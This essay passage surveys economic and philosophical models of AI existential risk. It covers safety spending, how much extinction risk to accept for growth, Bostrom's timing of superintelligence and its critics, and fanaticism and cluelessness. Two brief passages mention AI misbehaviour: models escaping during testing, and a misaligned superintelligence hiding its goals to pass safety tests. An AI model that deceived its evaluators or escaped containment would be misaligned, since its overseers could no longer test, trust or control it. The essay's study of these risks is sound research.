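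Chevalier's inference holds only if more money would have bought more safety at the same rate. If it would not, the low spending is much less surprising, because even people who value their safety highly have less reason to spend more when the extra money buys little protection. She mentions this possibility, and also suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to understand, citing a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence the highest priority among NASA's tasks. Her figures are better evidence of what governments are likely to spend than of what they should spend, and she accepts that Jones may be right about what they should spend.

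Covid-19 is Jones's main evidence that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a deadly risk. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death entirely would be worth $30,000 per person, or about 35% of GDP per person, so the 4% loss is not a measure of how much people valued avoiding the whole risk.

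The pandemic also gave people clearer reasons to act. Lashkari notes that Covid-19 was killing identifiable people and that the costs of responding were well defined. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home protected themselves in particular, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, spending by one country would protect all the others, including those that paid nothing.

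Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US analysis that counts only American lives leaves out 96% of the people who would be safer. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the measure is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would lose by paying for it alone, but a coalition that shared the bill would gain. Chevalier is less hopeful, because if the United States slowed its AI development, other countries might speed up theirs and cancel some of the benefit.

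### Paying to prevent several catastrophes

Governments face other dangers besides AI, and assessing them one by one can give the wrong answer. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) found that even if preventing each catastrophe is worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be. They measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid it, and the cost by a permanent tax on consumption (explained in their 2017 slides, *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*).

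Suppose there are ten possible catastrophes. Preventing each one would require a permanent 10% tax on consumption, and people would give up 12% of their consumption to prevent it. Each tax is worth paying on its own. But all ten together, each taking a tenth of what the others leave, would reduce people's consumption to 35% of its original level. Each tax makes people poorer, so the next one hurts more. If people dislike losing consumption as much as Jones assumes, the best policy in this kind of model is to prevent only two of the catastrophes, and preventing five would leave people worse off than preventing none.

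The best set of catastrophes to prevent also depends, in complicated ways, on people's aversion to risk and their patience. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* describes how Martin and Pindyck found this by applying their method to seven dangers, including a deadly virus, climate change and nuclear terrorism. That work treated a catastrophe as a loss of consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) extended it to deaths.

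Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year and would leave people almost as rich as before, so a government could assess it with little regard to its spending on other risks. In Jones's baseline, the government spends 15.8% of GDP on AI risk. If it then used the same reasoning for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, it would have to consider all the budgets together. Jones says that his model can include other dangers through the discount on future life, which would change the answer little if those dangers are small. That adjustment accounts for the chance of dying from something else, but not for the money spent on preventing it.

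### How much do people spend now?

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven philanthropic funders, whose grants for AI safety came to about $550 million in 2025 and may reach $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Total funding is considerably higher, because the figures exclude companies and governments, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

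Even so, Jones's figures are much larger. If companies and governments together spent five times as much as the philanthropists expect to give in 2026, the total would be about $11 billion, less than 4% of the $310 billion that equals 1% of US GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides from August 2025, he called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. For the benefits to match that spending at $10 million a life, it would have to remove about 0.3% of a 1% risk every year.

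Shulman and Thornley set aside far less for AI, at most $10 billion over ten years, when they believed the world was spending under $100 million a year on preventing AI catastrophes. That averages at most $1 billion a year, which the philanthropists' expected grants for 2026 already exceed. Shulman and Thornley's analysis strongly supports spending on that scale, but it gives much weaker support to spending a hundred times more, because the next $99 billion would probably go to less effective projects than the first $1 billion.

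## How much risk to accept for AI's benefits, and when to build it

Slowing AI down to make it safer also delays its benefits. Advanced AI might make people much richer and cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. Some researchers have therefore asked how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for these benefits, and how long people should wait for the risk to fall.

### Trading growth against extinction

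In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines a society that can run AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off for good. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption after they switch AI off.

Whether to run AI for another year depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of death, which is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so it is worth running. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are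 then equal.

How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the percentage, here called θ, by which the value of one more dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and if θ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| θ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
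|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists commonly use values across this whole range, so Jones's model can support either accepting a one in three chance of extinction or making almost no use of AI. The difference is even greater if AI could make people infinitely rich. With θ at 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain death. With θ at 2, wellbeing can't rise above 7 on a scale where life today is worth 6, so nobody should accept more than a one in seven chance of death, even for infinite wealth.

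Houlden (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's model by adding safety progress during a pause and economic growth that does not come from AI. Both additions can change the model's results considerably. With θ at 2, the society in Jones's model accepts a 4% chance of extinction to become 57% richer. If its economy grew by 2% a year without AI, it would become equally rich in about 23 years.

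Making AI safer can increase the total risk a society should accept. Suppose a pause halves the yearly risk in Jones's model to 0.5%. With θ at 1, the society should then run AI for 140 years instead of 40, which raises the total chance of extinction from 33% to 50%. Each year is safer, but many more years become worth the risk. Someone who wants humanity to survive for the sake of future generations should therefore not assume that safer AI will lead a society like this one to take less risk overall.

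Longer lives raise the tolerable risk much more reliably than greater wealth does. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less, but an extra year of healthy life may be worth as much to them as ever. Jones considers AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable one-off risk of extinction then rises to roughly 25 to 30%, even when θ is 2 or 3.

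A rough calculation shows where such figures come from. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future at another 1% a year. Their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. If AI halved their death rate, this would rise to about 67 years, so they would break even at a 25% risk of immediate death, even if AI made them no richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and is much weaker if AI too limited to threaten humanity could produce the same cures.

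### When people can learn but cannot go back

Jones assumes that society knows the risk from the start, but in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a society that learns about it over time. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. Businesses that have adopted it may be unable to switch back, which is a reason to adopt it slowly and learn more while society still has a choice.

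Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, its danger would become apparent at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without trouble, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later, beginning in the sectors where the harm would be smallest. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated businesses tend to adopt the technology too fast because other people bear some of the harm.

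This is good advice about AI that might disrupt a hospital or a power grid. It helps less with extinction, because ten years without an incident are reassuring only if limited use would have revealed the danger. If AI becomes able to overpower humanity only after it passes some level of ability, years of safe experience with weaker systems may be little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares several possible outcomes of advanced AI, from extinction to an economy of abundance. They find that a typical person would want to spend a great deal on reducing the risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody developed the technology at all. Humanity could also survive AI without reaching abundance. If survivors had only a 50% chance of infinite wealth and otherwise lived as people do now, the limit on acceptable risk in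 Jones's model with θ at 2 would fall from one in seven to one in thirteen.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents sometimes make. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, a patient who refuses surgery may soon die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

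He takes a person-affecting view and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if:

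(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The launch is therefore worth the risk if *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence only extended people's remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% figure is so high because the calculation values years of life in proportion to their number, so 1,400 years count as 35 times as valuable as 40. The figure is the highest acceptable risk when the choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom does not suggest launching a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone if it is possible to wait for a safer one.

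The surgery analogy also fits individuals much better than it fits humanity. Every individual will die without treatment, but humanity has no disease that will kill it within 40 years, because new people replace those who die. If the operation fails, everyone's children and grandchildren die too, and no further generations are born.

### How long to wait for safer AI

A simplified example, which is only an illustration, shows how the choice of patient affects the timing. Let *p* be the probability that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces *p* at a rate *k* per year. Let *m* be the background hazard, the yearly chance of losing the benefits by waiting. Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of *kp* a year. It also exposes people to the hazard *m*, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *m*(1 − *p*). The two are equal,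 and waiting stops being worthwhile, when:

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

Suppose *k* is 10% and *p* starts at 50%. Someone with 40 years left has a death rate of about 2.5% a year, so waiting is better for them until *p* falls to 20%, which takes about 9 years. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can ignore individual deaths and use the background existential risk instead. If that risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is better until *p* falls to about 1%, which takes about 39 years.

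Those 30 extra years reduce the risk of extinction from AI from 20% to 1%. But at a constant death rate of 2.5%, about 3.4 billion more of the people alive today would die before the launch. Both calculations use the same facts about AI and differ only in whose survival they count.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) resembles the version about humanity's survival. It weighs background risk that builds up each year against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the background risk would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent. In the illustration above, raising the background risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year would be enough to justify launching at a risk of nearly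 5%.

Binder also warns that selfish actors should accept more risk than this, so sharing safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For instance, a developer might launch only if the risk is below 20%, and so hold back at 30%. If a shared technique then cuts the risk to 18%, the developer launches, and everyone faces an 18% chance of death that they would not have faced that year.

Bostrom's own model adds the years that people live before the launch and the deaths that still occur after a successful one. If *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *p*₀ the initial risk, the best delay is:

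(1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

A result below zero means launching immediately. The table lists his delays for several rates of safety progress, along with the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile under the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Stop waiting when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
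| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research makes fast progress, a short delay removes most of the risk. If progress is very slow, people will die before waiting does them much good, so it may be best to launch even when the risk is very high. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes, or when the risk starts extremely high. In the first row, where the risk falls by only 1% a year, people who want to live as long as possible should accept a 69% chance of extinction.

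These delays depend heavily on the assumption that people could expect to live 1,400 years after a successful launch. If they could expect only 60, the best delay with a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress would be about 19 years instead of 9.4, because there would be less benefit to hurry for.

Pure time preference usually has a similar effect, because most of those 1,400 years are far away. At a rate of 3% a year, they count as only about 33 years, and the 40 years without superintelligence count as about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by 1% a year instead of 10%, time preference changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

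Discounting can also make an early launch more attractive if life afterwards would be much better, since impatient people want the improvement soon. When Bostrom keeps the 3% discount rate but makes life after the launch twice as good, the delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Making life a thousand times better would not shorten the delay much further, because once the improvement is large enough, the best launch date is the one that gives people the greatest chance of living to experience it.

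Most people would not bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. Bostrom accounts for this by making extra years worth less to someone who already has many, using a value from research on health decisions. At that value, a person would accept a gamble that doubled their remaining life only if the chance of dying was below 40%. With this adjustment, the 6.7-year delay rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 21%. This caution affects his results much less than changing θ affects Jones's.

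### A short pause once AGI exists

In these calculations, safety research makes steady progress and people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom next considers the period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he does not define precisely, and a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers could then test the actual system instead of a weaker predecessor and use its abilities in their work.

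In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 50% would fall to 39% by the time AGI arrived and to 20% after a pause of 1.3 years. Pausing for another five years would reduce it only to about 16%. With a 3% discount rate and moderate caution, the best pause is 1.3 years.

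If developers could reach AGI sooner, the best choice in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The launch would come five years earlier than with the pause alone, at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the initial risk is 80%, he finds no reason to speed up in this scenario, and the best pause is 2.2 years.

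The advice to hurry assumes that rapid safety progress will come with AGI, however early AGI is built. Researchers who had five fewer years to prepare might not know which tests to run, and would then gain less from the pause. The model also treats the pause as safe apart from deaths from ordinary causes, because it places the risk of catastrophe only at launch. But a dangerous system could escape during testing, as some much weaker models did in 2026, so building AGI early and trying to contain it could also lead to catastrophe.

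Bostrom also considers a version in which the system's initial risk is unknown and tests provide evidence about it. The initial risk could be 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%. If it passes one test, there is an 83% chance that its risk is 5%, and the average risk falls from 42.5% to 18%. The same test can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

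With such tests, a government or company should choose a policy for responding to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. The better the results, the stronger the reason to launch soon. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both scenarios because they wait mainly when waiting is useful.

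Bostrom points out that that benefit disappears if decision-makers ignore bad results. It also shrinks if the tests are misleading. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its intelligence or goals. The most dangerous systems could then be among those that pass most often, contrary to the model's assumption that they usually fail.

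### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if people will live longer anyway. In the simplified example, suppose ordinary medical progress reduces the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 1%. It is then better to wait until the risk falls to 9% instead of 20%, which takes 17 years instead of 9. Bostrom gives a similar example in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive.

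*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates what would change if a breakthrough lowered death rates without superintelligence, but one commenter on the forum version objects that it never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The criticism is fair because the paper's main results assume that death rates without superintelligence stay as they are. Other commenters mention cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a pause might still benefit from superintelligence later.

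Bostrom agrees that progress in ageing research or cryonics would be a reason to wait longer, but he replies that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone has chosen cryonics, even though there is some chance that present methods already work. He also thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which would be another reason to pause late. But new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. The same is true of treatments that a superintelligence invents, unless it can make testing and delivery much faster, so death rates might not fall as soon after the launch as his model assumes.

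He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall. Nearly general AI could help people make biological weapons or could push rival countries towards war. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 20%, a doubling of the death rate when AGI arrived would shorten the best pause from about nine months to less than four.

### Who gains from an early launch

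Using an average life expectancy ignores large differences between people. In the simplified example, someone with ten years left has a death rate of about 10% a year and should want to launch immediately, at a 50% risk. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12 years, until the risk is down to 14%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom expects them to prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable and healthy.

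Many governments and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a position called prioritarianism. One argument is that this position favours launching advanced AI sooner, because the sick and the old have less time to wait. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

One could object that it is bad to die at 20 but not especially bad to die at 90, after a full life. On that view, the young have the most to lose from an early launch of superintelligence, and the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom suspects that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend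 the rest in excellent health. These patients clearly valued staying alive, but the study does not show that they would have risked their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

He also thinks people's wishes for their families roughly cancel out, since an old person might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and a young person might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. These wishes may cancel out in a calculation of average life expectancy, but many parents would refuse to put their child's life at serious risk to lengthen their own, however many years they might gain.

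The poor benefit from an early launch only if they receive the treatments. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out most questions about who controls AI, and its model gives every survivor the same long life. A commenter on the paper fears that a few powerful people could use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there were a 10% chance of this, and a year of servitude were as bad as a year of the promised life was good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 77%. A given chance of servitude would count twice as much as the same chance of death, because servitude would both replace some of the good outcomes and cancel out others.

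### Why a pause could make things worse

No one can set the launch date alone, although the models assume that one person can. Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or require enforcement powerful enough to threaten people's freedom.

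These dangers depend on who pauses. A company ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead for extra safety work, and its pause would end naturally when another company caught up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive but says leads are now only a few months long. A few months may be enough for the first burst of safety progress in his model, but not for the full 1.3 years.

A government could impose a longer pause, though it might exempt its own military or keep the ban for too long. An international agreement could cover more developers, but countries might cheat. He thinks a limited deal might still be possible if the United States and China were equally close to building dangerous AI. Both could stop large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

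Governments can address some of these problems by designing a pause carefully, for example by setting an end date, including military projects and restricting the supply of chips while the pause lasts. The list also leaves out how a race to AGI could go wrong. If a developer follows the advice to move fast, its rivals may move just as fast, leaving nobody with a lead to use when the time comes to slow down.

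### Future generations and consent

The most common objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum is that it leaves out future people. One commenter compares the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill anybody to reach a goal. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, the commenter argues, they might have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and nobody would be here now. Bostrom replies that he does not regard the view as correct or complete. He says it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament, and he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

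He adds, correctly, that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. But there are many positions in between. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested one by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

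This result is the best reason to doubt that the paper supports much hurry. Near the date that is best for existing people, waiting longer harms them fairly little, while the benefit to future generations keeps growing. Someone can therefore prefer to wait a decade without accepting Bostrom's earlier argument in *Astronomical Waste* that safety justifies delays of millions of years.

Häggström objects that people alive today care about much more than how long they live. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1% and think the question absurd. He offers no survey to support this. But many people alive today do want the world to continue after they die, and a calculation that counts only their own years of life leaves that wish out.

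His other objection is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but Häggström notes that the paper does not address whether humanity has agreed to the operation. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. When a forum commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that one can study how a choice would affect people without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expects that the real decision will not come from an ideally legitimate process, so he thinks it is useful to know which decision to push for.

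A doctor's explanation of a treatment is useful because the patient can then refuse it. Individuals could not refuse the launch of a superintelligence, so the calculation cannot by itself justify imposing the risk on them, even if their life expectancy would increase.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations, digital minds and several stranger considerations that he believes matter, and he originally planned to also examine the best date for reducing existential risk. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell critics that the conclusions are only the results of a calculation and not his recommendations. Häggström also worries that the heads of AI companies will use the paper to justify going faster. That would ignore much of the paper, because pausing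 before deployment is the best choice in its models for many of the risks these company heads themselves describe.

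## Deciding when probabilities are tiny or unknown

Bostrom's timing models give an answer once someone supplies the numbers, such as a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Sometimes the probability is tiny and the value at stake is enormous, and multiplying them gives a result that few people can accept. In other cases, nobody knows the probability, or even whether an action raises or lowers it.

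### A tiny chance of an enormous gain

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 to give. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with the money. A very speculative research project would almost certainly achieve nothing with it, but might discover how to run vast numbers of happy minds on computers in the distant future. If the chance of success is one in 10²⁴ and the number of minds is 10³⁰, the research creates a million lives in expectation, so by expected value the donor should fund it and let one person die of malaria. If the chance were a trillion times smaller, a trillion times more minds would give the same result. Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough prize is better than the certain benefit.

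Wilkinson's own intuition is against the gamble, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. His main argument is that people who refuse the gamble have to accept something worse.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works 99.9% of the time, then for one for 100 years that works about 99.8% of the time, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years of life by ten and barely lowers the chance that the ticket works. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he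 dies that night.

Every swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. One response, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, is to accept every swap. A timid response is to hold that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning. A third is to deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better.

Timidity looks implausible in particular cases. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person thinks that no 9.9% chance would be better, however many lives it could save. Now suppose the prize changes so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. This is clearly an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and taking one life from the fallback, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people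 and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first, which the timid person denies.

Someone might refuse the donor's gamble because they think value has a ceiling, so that extra lives matter less as the world's total value approaches it. Wilkinson also objects that how much it matters to save people today would then depend on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt. Removing the ceiling doesn't solve the problem. If people are uncertain enough about the past, adding its unknown value to both options can make the gamble at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Hardly anyone denies that such an option is better. But the same person may know that, whatever archaeologists discovered about the past, they would then stop preferring the gamble.

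Recklessness also has a drawback, because a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, to the certainty of a billion good years for humanity. Beckstead and Thomas think all three options are hard to accept, and they do not choose between them.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He sets the cut-off at about one in two quadrillion, far lower than the one in 10,000 that the naturalist Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century. Under either cut-off, the donor could buy bednets.

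A cut-off gives bad advice when people face a small risk many times. The chance of a serious crash on any one car journey is well below one in 10,000, so Buffon's rule would imply that seat belts are never worth wearing. The advice also depends on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any plausible cut-off, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off. Someone who ignored all of these outcomes would see no reason to want the ten years.

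Tail discounting avoids this second problem. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice at each end, however the outcomes are described. But the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that a person who follows it can be led through a series of trades into paying for something they could have kept for free.

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, still thinks it reasonable to reject fanaticism. He argues that some of these objections apply only to the less plausible moderate views, and that the others are problems for fanatics too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that rational people can differ a good deal in how they respond to extreme risks, but that neither the most thorough fanaticism nor the most thorough opposition to it is rational.

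### Does this matter for AI?

The risk of an AI catastrophe is not tiny on most published estimates. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's cut-off. But the effect that one person or organisation has on the risk may be tiny. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, $1 billion of safety work lowers extinction risk by one in 100,000, and a $100 donation lowers it by one in a trillion. Both effects are below Buffon's cut-off but above Monton's.

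Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, partly because people often act as part of a group. According to *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, she imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. If there are 10,000 defences, each with a 0.1% chance of working, nobody who judged each launch separately would bother, yet launching them all would almost certainly save the world. The comparison applies to AI safety only if the various efforts push in the same direction, and people disagree about whether they do.

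A tiny probability is also different from a tiny *change* in a substantial one. Cutting a 10% risk of extinction by one in a million leaves it at 9.9999%. Tail discounting would not dismiss this change, because it ignores only a slice of probability much smaller than 10%. A rule that did dismiss all such changes would lead to bad results over many choices. Suppose a government following this rule is offered 100,000 measures, each of which would cut the 10% risk by one in a million, and each time it saves 1,000 lives for certain instead. It would save 100 million people but leave the whole risk in place, when removing the risk would have saved 800 million lives in expectation.

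An AI safety donor need not be a fanatic, because the case for donating may not require an astronomical future. If Greaves and MacAskill's assumption is right, AI safety work would save lives more cheaply than bednets even with the constant 20% risk per century in *High risk, low reward*.

### When effects are hard to predict

Besides being small, the effects of present actions on the distant future may fade or be impossible to foresee. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether even someone who maximises expected value should therefore favour near-term benefits. He compares spending on extinction risk with spending on global health, and supposes that each year there is some chance of an event that cancels whatever difference the extinction-risk spending made. For example, the spending might prevent one catastrophe, only for another to destroy humanity later.

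If the yearly rate of such events is *r*, the difference survives for *t* years with probability e^(−*rt*). In his model of steady expansion through space, the volume that humanity occupies grows with the cube of time. The expected value of preventing extinction is then roughly proportional to:

∫ *t*³e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 6/*r*⁴

A rate ten times lower therefore makes the spending about 10,000 times more valuable. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the rate is 13% per century, about ten times the break-even level, but gives a 1% chance to a rate of 0.13%, about a tenth of that level. That 1% chance alone makes spending on extinction risk about 100 times better in expectation than the alternative use of the money.

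Tarsney finds that expected value favours work on the long-term future across a wide range of assumptions, but on some plausible views only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. Uncertainty about the future therefore brings back the problem of fanaticism. Anyone who wants to defend this work without relying on such probabilities has to argue that lasting safety is reasonably likely, which is the disputed claim behind the time of perils hypothesis.

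His models assume that the spending lowers the risk at least slightly. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, considers what to do when people cannot tell even that. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might leaving them on the kerb. With no reason to think either more likely, one can ignore both possibilities. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

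Slowing AI, for example, could give safety researchers more time, but it could also hand the lead to less careful developers. Suppose the evidence is consistent with a slowdown removing anywhere from 1 to 5 percentage points of risk and adding anywhere from 0 to 4. The net effect could then be anything from a 5-point reduction in risk to a 3-point increase. An analyst could take the midpoint, a 1-point reduction, but the evidence doesn't make it more credible than any other figure in the range.

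*Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2021) examines a more modest rule for such cases. People keep the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing one, and an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. Under this rule, both slowing AI and not slowing it are permissible. Mogensen argues that the rule also permits giving to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that prevents malaria, because nobody can rule out that the long-run effects of saving lives are worse. Because the rule permits so much, it gives governments little help in deciding what to do.

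Cluelessness is a weaker objection to narrower measures. It is hard to find a serious argument that protecting an AI model from theft makes extinction more likely. People can also learn more about a slowdown's likely effects, for instance by finding out how far other countries are behind the leading developers and whether inspectors could detect secret training.

### One decision under several rules

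A hypothetical regulator must either license the training of a powerful new AI system or halt it for two years. The table gives invented figures for the risk of extinction in three possible situations. The regulator does not know which situation is real.

| Situation | Risk if licensed | Risk if halted |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | 0% | 0% |
| It is dangerous, and other developers stop too | 10% | 2% |
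| It is dangerous, and a less careful developer trains one instead | 10% | 14% |

In every situation, halting also causes 10 million deaths by delaying medical research, which is equivalent to about an eighth of a percentage point of risk.

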